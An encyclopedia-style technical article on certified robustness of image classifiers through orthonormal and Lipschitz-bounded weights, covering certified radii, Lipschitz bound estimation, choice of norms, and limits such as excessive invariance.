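# Orthonormal and Lipschitz-bounded weights as a defence against adversarial perturbations

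## What the defence is and what it promises

Orthonormal and Lipschitz-bounded weights are a defence for neural networks against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. The defence constrains the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that no layer increases the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor, usually 1. A small change to the input can then change the network's output only a little. If the network's answer also scores higher than every alternative by a wide enough margin, a short calculation proves that no small change to the input can change the answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

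### Scores, perturbations and distances

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. For a photograph, it might produce 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck". The prediction is "cat", and the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, is 1.5. An attacker has to close that gap to change the prediction.

Small changes to an input can easily fool an ordinary network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small for a person to notice can make deep image classifiers go wrong, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. A group led by Battista Biggio had independently shown that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field.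 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues soon introduced a fast, simple method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They moved every input value by the same tiny amount, choosing for each value the direction that increased the network's error. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the maximum norm is the size of the largest single change. For example, the perturbation (0.3, −0.4) has Euclidean norm 0.5 and maximum norm 0.4. The two can differ much more on images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and shifting each by 0.01 gives a maximum norm of 0.01 but a Euclidean norm of about 0.55. Work on orthonormal weights mostly uses the Euclidean norm, which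 suits it because these matrices preserve Euclidean length.

### How far a layer can stretch

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For f(x) = 3x it is 3, since inputs 0.1 apart always give outputs 0.3 apart. Formally, it is the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y. The exact value is usually too hard to compute for a deep network, so people compute an upper limit on it, called a Lipschitz bound. A bound higher than the exact value is still valid but less useful.

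A basic network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a simple nonlinear function called an activation. Activations cause little trouble. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has Lipschitz constant 1, so it never moves two inputs further apart. For example, it takes 2 and −1, which are 3 apart, to 2 and 0, which are 2 apart. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrected the constant for the sigmoid, an older S-shaped activation, from 1 in the earlier literature to 1/4.

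The stretching happens in the matrices. Multiplying by a matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the matrix's singular values. For example, the matrix with 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3 and 0.5, because it turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes of those lengths. The largest singular value, here 3, is called the spectral norm, and it equals the Lipschitz constant of multiplying by the matrix.

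The size of a matrix's entries or rows does not determine its spectral norm. In a 100 by 100 matrix with 0.1 in every position, each row has length 1, yet the spectral norm is 10, because all the rows point the same way and their effects add up. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that limiting the length of the rows controls the spectral norm only if the rows are also perpendicular.

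An orthonormal matrix has perpendicular rows or columns of length 1, and all its singular values are 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) sends (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1. If a matrix W has orthonormal columns, then WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, so ‖Wz‖² = zᵀWᵀWz = zᵀz = ‖z‖² for every vector z. Luo and colleagues explain that a square or tall orthonormal matrix therefore preserves every length, while a wide one has fewer outputs than inputs and must send some nonzero vectors to zero. For example, the single row (0.6, 0.8) sends (0.8, −0.6) to zero. A wide orthonormal matrix still never lengthens a vector, so its Lipschitz constant is also 1.

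Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers gives a bound for the whole network. Ten layers with constant 2 give a bound of 1,024, and ten layers with constant 1 give a bound of 1. A 1-Lipschitz network is one whose scores never move further than its input does. It can be built with orthonormal matrices or by dividing each matrix by its spectral norm. But the division shrinks the small singular values along with the large one, and *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on object detection, gives the usual objection that small singular values weaken the gradients, the signals from which the network learns.

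### Protection without an attack in the loop

Researchers call this defence attack-independent because the designer sets the constraint by looking at the weights, without generating any adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training, the best-known alternative, runs an attack inside the training loop to look for the perturbation that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this procedure as a min–max problem. Adversarial training often makes networks much harder to fool, but because the attack only approximates the worst perturbation, it gives no guarantee against perturbations that the attack missed.

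That gap mattered a lot in practice. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) lists defences that hid gradients, transformed inputs or tried to detect attacks, all of which attackers later got around. Many of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, were broken soon after the acceptances were announced. A valid Lipschitz bound avoids this cycle because the inequality holds for all pairs of inputs, including those nobody has thought to try, whether the change comes from an attacker, noise or a broken sensor.

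The guarantee applies to any attack method, but it depends on how distance is measured. A proof in the Euclidean norm covers every perturbation up to a stated Euclidean length and none beyond it, even if the longer ones look natural.

Brau and colleagues compare Lipschitz-bounded networks with two other ways to prove robustness, formal verification and randomized smoothing. Formal verification encodes the network and the permitted perturbations as constraints for a solver. It can check a network that someone else trained, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the computation required makes it impractical for large ones. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. It works with any base classifier, but each prediction requires many evaluations, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. A Lipschitz-bounded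 network needs only one ordinary evaluation per prediction and gives a deterministic guarantee, but the constraint restricts its architecture and training.

### Lower sensitivity and a proved radius

Papers on "Lipschitz" defences make two quite different promises, and it is easy to take one for the other.

The weaker promise is that the network will be less sensitive in general. Methods that make this promise typically use a soft constraint, which is a penalty or partial correction that pushes the weights towards the bound without guaranteeing that they meet it. Without that guarantee, nobody can say how large a perturbation is safe for a particular image. The evidence for these methods is accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack. This number is an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack may lower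 it.

The stronger promise is a certified radius for each input, a distance within which provably no perturbation can change the prediction. This requires a valid Lipschitz bound. A designer can either impose a hard constraint, meaning a construction or update rule under which the weights always satisfy the bound in exact arithmetic, or train more freely and compute a bound for the finished weights. The radius is then the margin divided by the bound, up to a constant factor. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size. This measure of performance is a lower bound on the network's true robustness.

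A network trained with a soft constraint can still be certified if its Lipschitz bound is computed, but many papers with soft constraints omit this step. For example, if each of twenty layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 1.05 to the twentieth power, or about 2.65. Certificates based on this bound are valid, with radii 2.65 times smaller than those of a 1-Lipschitz network with the same margins. Treating the network as 1-Lipschitz can overstate every radius by the same factor.

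A small Lipschitz constant alone is not evidence of robustness. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 shrinks its Lipschitz constant and its margins by the same factor, leaving every prediction and every successful attack unchanged. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) raises this objection against the early arguments for Lipschitz control. By the same reasoning, a very robust network can have a very large Lipschitz constant.

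A large margin means little without the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For ResNet-56, an ordinary convolutional network, the margin was 10.2 at the image and fell to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24. This example illustrates the mechanism, but a single image is weak evidence about averages.

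Even the stronger promise is only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network classifies a cat as a dog by a wide margin, that wrong prediction gets a large certified radius. A provable radius can also be too small to be useful. For a linear classifier, a textbook formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary, but if the margins are small, the formula only proves that the classifier is fragile.

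### Where the idea came from

Szegedy and colleagues linked adversarial perturbations to spectral norms in the same paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". They used the largest singular value of each layer in the image classifier AlexNet to bound how much that layer could amplify a perturbation. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, and their product, which bounds the whole network, is about 793,000. With a bound that large, a margin of 10 yields a radius of roughly 0.00001, far less than one step in the brightness of a single pixel. They noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial perturbations, but that large bounds do not prove such perturbations exist. They suggested penalising the bounds during training but took the idea no further in the paper.

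Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave formal guarantees for individual inputs in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They bounded how quickly the gap between the winning score and each rival could close within a ball around the given input, rather than using one constant for all inputs. They did this because an ideal classifier is almost flat within a class and steep between classes, and a global constant reflects only the steep parts. In networks with a single hidden layer, the local method gave radii up to eight times larger than the global one. But the computation it required grew rapidly with depth, and they worked it out only for such shallow networks and for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

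That was a fair verdict on networks trained without any constraint, but it was less clear that the global constant itself was to blame. In one unconstrained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the bound computed from the layers was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using the slope near each input instead of that global slope gained only a further factor of about 1.13. Most of the slack apparently came from multiplying the layers' worst cases together, which assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is always the direction the next layer stretches most. Square orthonormal matrices avoid this because they scale all directions equally, and a product of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

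Cisse and colleagues had already turned orthonormal weights into a training method in 2017. Their Parseval networks are named after a generalisation of orthogonal matrices to non-square shapes. After every ordinary training step, the method moves each weight matrix back towards having orthonormal rows. The resulting singular values are close to 1 but not exactly 1, and the paper reports accuracy under attack but no certified radii. Parseval networks therefore offer only the weaker promise, although people often cite them as the start of this line of work.

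Much of the later work pursued the stronger promise by using hard constraints, but it was long confined to small models. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion.

Someone who builds or judges such a network first derives the certified radius from the Lipschitz bound and decides which perturbations it should cover. They then work through the constraints on plain weight matrices and their activations, followed by those on convolutions, residual blocks and attention. Training has to widen the margins, because otherwise the radii will be valid but close to zero. The last steps are to measure certified accuracy and the trade-offs it requires, to try adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, and to check that the program issuing the radii is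 a sound certifier, meaning that it never certifies a prediction as robust when it is not.

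## Computing a guaranteed radius from a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound on the whole network limits how fast the margin between the highest class score and any other can shrink as the input changes. Dividing the margin by this limit gives the certified radius.

### From single layers to the whole network

Suppose that a layer g has a Lipschitz constant of at most A, and that the next layer f has one of at most B. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

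‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ B‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ AB‖x − x′‖.

The two layers together therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at most AB, and repeating the argument covers any number of layers. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, cancel in the subtraction. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove two more rules for networks with branches. If two branches have constants A and B, adding their outputs gives a constant of at most A + B, and placing them side by side in a longer vector gives at most √(A² + B²). For constants of 3 and 4, these bounds are 7 and 5.

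Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax never changes how the classes rank, so the calculation can use the scores from before the softmax.

### From the scores to the prediction

Let the whole vector of scores be L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. Suppose that the network predicts class y, and consider any rival class j. A perturbation δ changes the score of y by some amount a and the score of j by some amount b. The Lipschitz bound limits the length of the whole vector of changes, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The gap between the two scores changes by a − b, and

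(a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2L²‖δ‖².

The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖. Every rival starts at least the margin behind, so none can catch up as long as

‖δ‖ < margin / (√2·L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the winning score falls by exactly as much as the rival's rises. Brau and colleagues give versions for other norms, such as the maximum norm, where the factor is 2.

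If a 1-Lipschitz network produces the scores 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. The worst perturbation of that size would lower the first score by 0.25 and raise the second by 0.25, leaving them tied at 0.95.

An unconstrained network with three layers whose spectral norms are 3, 4 and 2 has a Lipschitz bound of 24. With a margin of 10, its certified radius is 10/(24√2), or about 0.295, which is smaller than in the previous example even though the margin is twenty times larger.

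Multiplying the 1-Lipschitz network's scores by ten leaves the radius at 5/(10√2), or 0.354, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant grow together.

The bound depends only on the weights, so a program can compute it once and reuse it for every input. Certifying an input then takes little more computation than classifying it. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours on the same images.

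### A separate constant for each pair of classes

The formula above treats all pairs of classes alike, which often wastes some of the radius. In most classifiers, the last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the same internal features h(x), using one row of weights for each class. The gap between classes y and j is then (w_y − w_j)·h(x) plus a constant, where w_y and w_j are the two rows. If the layers before the last one have a combined Lipschitz bound K, this gap cannot change faster than K‖w_y − w_j‖. The certified radius is the smallest value, over all rivals j, of

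(score of y − score of j) / (K‖w_y − w_j‖).

The certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) computes the Lipschitz constant for every pair of classes in advance. To certify a prediction at a chosen radius ε, it checks that the predicted class's score exceeds each other class's score by more than ε times the constant for that pair.

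For example, suppose K is 1 and the rows for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0). Suppose also that the scores, after adding biases, are again 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The last layer has a spectral norm of about 1.65, so the formula with a single constant gives a radius of 0.5/(1.65√2), or about 0.21. With separate constants, "dog" cannot overtake "cat" within a distance of 0.5/0.632, or about 0.79, and "truck" cannot overtake it within 1.1/2, or 0.55. The certified radius is the smaller of these, 0.55. "Truck" determines the radius despite having the lowest score, because the gap between "cat" and "truck" can shrink much faster than the gap between "cat" and "dog".

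Using a separate constant for each pair of classes never gives a smaller radius than using the single constant L = K‖W‖, where K bounds the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers and W is the last layer's matrix. The difference between two rows of W is Wᵀ times a vector of length √2, so its length is at most √2·‖W‖. If the rows are orthonormal, every difference has length exactly √2 and the two formulas agree. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the formula with separate constants is exact for a linear classifier.

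The gain can be large in trained networks. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, compared the options on networks they had trained for robustness. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, bounding each gap directly gave an average constant of 64, compared with 213 from adding the separate constants of the two scores and 420 from √2·L. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 11.3, 18.3 and 23.4, a gain of only about a factor of two over √2·L. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of classes, reaching 499,500 for 1,000 classes, and the paper lists this growth as a limitation for training.

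### Measuring an ordinary network after training

Training a network in the usual way and measuring its Lipschitz constant afterwards rarely produces a useful radius, even though every standard feed-forward network has such a constant.

One obstacle is that the exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. A ReLU network is linear within any region of inputs where the same neurons are on. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among these linear pieces, and n hidden neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on–off patterns. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proves that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for a network with two weight matrices and one ReLU layer between them, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

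Multiplying the layers' spectral norms takes little compute, but the resulting bound can be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux fitted small networks to a function of two variables, where a search over a fine grid comes close to the true constant. The product was 33 for a four-layer network, where the grid search gave 6.6, and 19,248 for a ten-layer network, where it gave 17.

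The product is exact only if the directions of greatest stretch line up from one matrix to the next, and ReLU can do little to align them because it only passes values through or sets them to zero. Scaman and Virmaux showed that, in an idealised case with wide layers, random directions and one dominant singular value per matrix, each activation layer multiplies the overestimate by about π. With five matrices and four activation layers, the product is about 97 times too large.

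They also proposed SeqLip, a better estimate that takes the alignment between neighbouring layers into account. It cut the bound for the ten-layer network from 19,248 to 2,463, and the bound for one trained copy of AlexNet from 36.2 million to 5.45 million. The lower AlexNet figure may not be a valid bound, because it came from a greedy search that can miss the true maximum.

Even a perfect estimate of the Lipschitz constant would not guarantee a large certified radius, because ordinary training does not try to move the decision boundary away from the data. Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of only 0.012 for an ordinarily trained network. An attack on that network found adversarial perturbations with a median size of 0.97, so no valid certificate could have had a larger median radius. When the researchers trained the same architecture to have large margins relative to its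 Lipschitz bound, the median certified radius was 1.02, larger than the median perturbation that fooled the first network.

Training against the bound also makes it more accurate. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues found that the layer product was over ten million for an ordinary network and 15.8 for a network trained to be certified. They searched for the steepest slopes in the second network and showed that its true constant was at least 11.0, about 70% of the bound. The same ratio was 83% on MNIST and 47% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes. With the same certificate formula, an exact global constant could have raised the CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy from 58% to at most 64%, the value obtained by replacing the bound with the steepest slope found.

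The steepest slope found by a search is useful for this kind of check, but it cannot certify a radius because it is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and dividing by too small a constant gives too large a radius. Estimates from randomly sampled gradients have the same problem.

### Tighter estimates and their costs

Better estimators of the Lipschitz constant are still useful for networks that someone else has trained and for guaranteeing larger radii for robust networks. They use facts about the activations that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants leaves out.

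*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, LipSDP, which uses a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that requires certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. The layer product is based only on the fact that an activation's output changes by no more than its input. LipSDP also uses the fact that a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. If the input changes by s, the output changes by some t between 0 and s, so t(s − t) ≥ 0. This rules out, for example, an output that falls when the input rises.

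Consider a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₀ and W₁. If the input changes by u, the inputs to the neurons change by s = W₀u, their outputs change by some t, and the scores change by W₁t. LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ for which some nonnegative multipliers λᵢ satisfy

ρ‖u‖² − ‖W₁t‖² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢtᵢ(sᵢ − tᵢ) for all u and t.

In the real network, the right-hand side is never negative, so ‖W₁t‖ ≤ √ρ·‖u‖ and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound. Because both sides are quadratic in u and t, a solver can check the condition for all values at once from the eigenvalues of a single matrix.

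The 2019 paper offers versions that range from one multiplier per layer to one for every pair of neurons. The pairwise version gave the tightest results, but it is not a safe basis for a certificate because it assumes that the difference between two neurons obeys the same inequality as a single neuron, which can fail for ReLU. Suppose one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 while another's rises from −2 to −1. Both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0. The difference between the changes is s = 0 for the inputs and t = 1 for the outputs, so t(s − t) = −1, which violates the inequality. The 2023 paper by Fazlyab and colleagues restates the method with only one multiplier per neuron, which avoids this error.

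The main drawback of LipSDP is the amount of computation it needs, since its matrix grows with the total number of neurons. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) split the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which helps most in deep networks. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani solve a small problem at each stage of the network, so computation grows only in proportion to depth. Another variant in the ECLipsE family replaces each small problem with an explicit formula and runs almost instantly. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as generally much less scalable than the layer product.

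LipLT, from the 2023 paper by Fazlyab and colleagues, is a compromise between the two. It splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder with a smaller slope. For ReLU, max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. A network with one hidden layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖‖W₀‖.

This bound is never larger than the layer product, because ‖W₁W₀‖ is at most ‖W₁‖‖W₀‖. For example, if the matrices have spectral norms 4 and 5 but their product has spectral norm 6, the bound falls from 20 to 13. In deeper networks, the method repeats the split at every layer. The number of matrix norms to compute grows with the square of the depth, although many can be computed in parallel on a graphics processor.

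On MNIST, a network trained with LipLT reached 63.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58, while the layer product could certify barely 1% of the test images. The comparison somewhat favours LipLT, since training had adjusted the weights to make its bound small, but it shows that the choice of estimator can determine whether a network appears to have any certified robustness.

Another way to tighten the estimate is to use a local bound, as Hein and Andriushchenko did. Such a bound holds only within a ball of some radius R, so the certified radius cannot exceed R. Suppose that a gap of 0.5 can close at a rate of at most 1 within a ball of radius 0.2. Dividing the gap by the rate gives 0.5, but the certified radius is only 0.2. If the rate is at most 1.25 within a ball of radius 0.4, the certified radius rises to 0.4. The best R balances the size of the ball against the steeper slopes a larger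 one may contain. In the ECLipsE family, the local versions come close to the network's exact slope when the region is small enough.

Local bounds must be recalculated for every input. In the timing test by Leino and colleagues, a method with local bounds took 5.8 seconds to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, about 14 times as long as their global bound, and used roughly ten times the memory.

They also proved that if local bounds certify a finite set of inputs at radius ε, another classifier makes the same predictions on those inputs and certifies them all at that radius with a single global constant. Two certified inputs with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would have to receive both predictions. With two classes, a boundary can therefore separate the inputs while staying more than ε away from each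 of them. The new classifier's score is the distance to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input changes this score by at most the distance moved, so 1 serves as the global constant.

The theorem shows that a good classifier need not be flat within each class and steep in between, because a score with the same slope everywhere can certify just as many of these inputs. But it does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier, or that the classifier will do well on new inputs. In the networks that Leino and colleagues trained, the average slope they found near test images was only 6% to 35% of the global bound, depending on the dataset, so local bounds might still have enlarged some radii.

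### Wrong predictions and missing certificates

A certified prediction may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer at the time of prediction. Researchers can discard wrong predictions when they compute certified accuracy on labelled test images, but someone using the network on new images has no labels to check against.

An input without a certificate may still be robust. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) notes that a loose product of layer bounds makes a certifier reject more inputs than necessary. In experiments by Leino and colleagues at a radius of 0.3, an ordinary MNIST network had 96.9% accuracy under a standard gradient-based attack but a certified accuracy of zero. Its true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between those figures. Their own network had 97.8% accuracy under attack and 95.7% certified accuracy, a range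 of about two percentage points.

Even with an exact Lipschitz constant, some robust inputs can go uncertified. The formula is based on the gap between the scores closing at the fastest possible rate all the way to the boundary. If the scores change more slowly around a particular input, the boundary is further away than the certified radius.

A classifier that predicts more than one class has inputs right next to its decision boundary, so for any positive radius, some inputs cannot be certified. Leino and colleagues handle these by adding an extra output that means "not certified". If the network predicts a class only when it can certify a radius of ε/2, two inputs within ε of each other can never be assigned different classes. The user must decide what to do with the inputs labelled "not certified".

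## Choosing which perturbations the guarantee should cover

A certificate covers every perturbation up to a fixed length, called the radius, in one norm. Before building a network, a designer has to decide which norm best describes the perturbations that matter and how large a radius is worth certifying. The margin formula applies in other norms with a different constant factor, but the Lipschitz bound has to be in the same norm as the radius. A network built for one norm usually gives poor guarantees in another.

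### What the standard radii allow

Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness in an ordinary image file is 1/255. On CIFAR-10, the usual Euclidean radius is 36/255, or about 0.141, and a common maximum-norm radius is 8/255, or about 0.031. A guarantee at this Euclidean radius does not cover all perturbations within the maximum-norm radius, even though 36/255 is the larger number. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, about twelve times the Euclidean radius.

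An attacker can spread a Euclidean budget over many pixel values or concentrate it on a few. The table gives the largest possible change, in brightness steps, when every altered value changes by the same amount. It covers the usual CIFAR-10 radius and a radius of 1 on a 224 by 224 image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Where the change goes | CIFAR-10, radius 36/255 | ImageNet, radius 1 |
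|---|---|---|
| One colour value | 36 | 255 |
| One pixel (3 values) | 21 | 147 |
| 100 pixels (300 values) | 2.1 | 15 |
| Every value | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Neither budget is enough to turn a single black pixel white, which takes a perturbation of length √3, or about 1.73. Turning a 10-by-10-pixel black patch white takes about 17.3, so certificates at these radii do not cover stickers. They also do not cover many changes that a person would hardly notice. For example, moving a vertical black-white edge by one pixel over the full height of a CIFAR-10 image changes 96 values by 1, a perturbation of length about 9.8.

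Even faint sensor noise can exceed the certified radius of 0.141. Noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step has a typical length of about 0.22 on a CIFAR-10 image. Such noise rarely changes a prediction, because a random direction is rarely close to the worst one, but the certificate does not guarantee that the prediction will stay the same.

### Networks for the maximum norm

For an input with n values, a Euclidean radius of r guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only r/√n. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only 0.65/255, and the loss grows with resolution. In the other direction, a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 8/255, because a Euclidean perturbation can have its whole length in one value.

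An alternative is to bound every layer in the maximum norm. In that norm, the Lipschitz constant of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, so it is enough to keep each row's sum at or below 1. The resulting certificates are valid, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that such networks can do very badly on simple tasks.

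The logical OR of d inputs is true if at least one input is 1. In the maximum norm, the all-zero input is at distance 1 from any input with a single 1, so an ideal classifier could certify a radius of 1/2 for all of them. A neuron whose absolute weights sum to 1 must divide that total among the d inputs. Changing the input with the smallest weight from 0 to 1 raises the output by at most 1/d, so the certified radius is at most 1/(2d). With 100 inputs, that is 0.005 instead of 0.5. The proof shows that neither more layers nor a different activation applied to each neuron separately can raise this limit. It also gives a dataset with such a limit for every non-constant Boolean function whose value does not depend on the order of its inputs.

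Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, had already found a way around the problem by replacing the weighted sum. Each neuron in their ℓ∞-distance network stores a vector w and a number b, and outputs

max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b,

where the maximum is over all inputs i. For x = (0.2, 0.9), w = (0.5, 0.1) and b = 0, the output is 0.8. Moving every input by at most δ changes the output by at most δ. Since this is true of every neuron, each layer is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm whatever its weights are, and the certified radius is half the margin. Euclidean distances would not work in the same way. All 5,120 neurons in a layer could change by δ at once, moving the layer's output by up to √5,120, or about 72, times δ.

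A neuron of this kind can also compute OR with the full radius of 1/2. If b and every wᵢ equal −c for a large enough c, its output is the largest input. The 2022 paper proves that two layers of these neurons can represent any Boolean function.

L-infinity distance nets are hard to train, because a single input determines each neuron's output and so almost all gradients are zero. In direct training, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in a full pass through the data. The 2021 team therefore began with a smoother norm, the eighth root of the sum of eighth powers, raised the exponent gradually to 1,000 and finished with the true maximum. Their network reached 33.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. Adding a small conventional network on top raised this to 35.4%, above the previous best of 33.4%. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*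 (2021) improved the training method and reached 40.1% with the plain network.

The 2022 paper generalises the design in SortNet, whose neurons sort their inputs and take a weighted sum of the sorted values. Sorting is slow, so the practical version uses weights that shrink by a constant factor from each value to the next. The weighted sum then equals the average maximum when each input has a fixed chance of being dropped, so training can use one random draw instead of sorting. SortNet reached 40.4% at 8/255, only slightly more than the improved distance network, and 56.9% at 2/255. COLT, a solver-based method, certified 60.5% at 2/255, but it took roughly 100,000 seconds to certify the test set, while SortNet took eight seconds.

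Zhang and colleagues note that their impossibility results do not apply to the Euclidean norm. The results also assume that the bound comes from constraining each layer separately, so they might not apply when the network as a whole has a tighter bound.

### When a radius is too large

If a change within the certified radius turns a 3 into a 5, the network must misclassify the 5. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) drew attention to networks that ignore meaningful changes. Carlini and Tramèr (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, then found that networks trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations were more prone to ignoring such changes than undefended ones.

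Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give the clearest demonstration that a perturbation within a fixed budget can change which digit people see, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They wrote a program that took an MNIST digit, found the closest training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it within the budget. They also altered some digits by hand, and asked 40 people to label the results. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

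The researchers then tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at that radius. It agreed with the human labels on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but its definition of accuracy kept the original label as the right answer even when people now saw a different digit. A Lipschitz certificate with the same radius would have the same problem. A radius of 0.4 is extreme, since 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

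A smaller radius avoids this contradiction, but no simple norm matches human judgement. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation of Euclidean length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A network that resists all perturbations of that length must give the goldfinch and pineapple images the same label, but one certified only at much smaller radii may still misclassify images after harmless changes. They also proved that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task, because a classifier with such a distance could copy the label of the nearest example.

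The standard Euclidean radii are far below 19, so a direct contradiction is unlikely there. But keeping the radius small may not be enough. On MNIST, even networks trained against maximum-norm perturbations below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on the images whose class had changed. The researchers attribute this to the dataset, whose digits are so clean and centred that a crude feature, such as the number of bright pixels, helps to predict the label and survives large perturbations. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

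Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on ordinary adversarial images together with images whose true class had changed. The table shows the accuracy of their MNIST networks on each kind.

| Training | Ordinary adversarial images | Class-changing images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 80% |
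| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds at once | 79% | 71% |

Joint training gave a better balance but did not match the best result in either column. Each test used only 100 images. Rauter and colleagues also found that the earlier program's labels were unreliable, and had ten people relabel 500 images for training. The unreliable labels do not affect the 2020 comparison with human judgement, which used labels from people.

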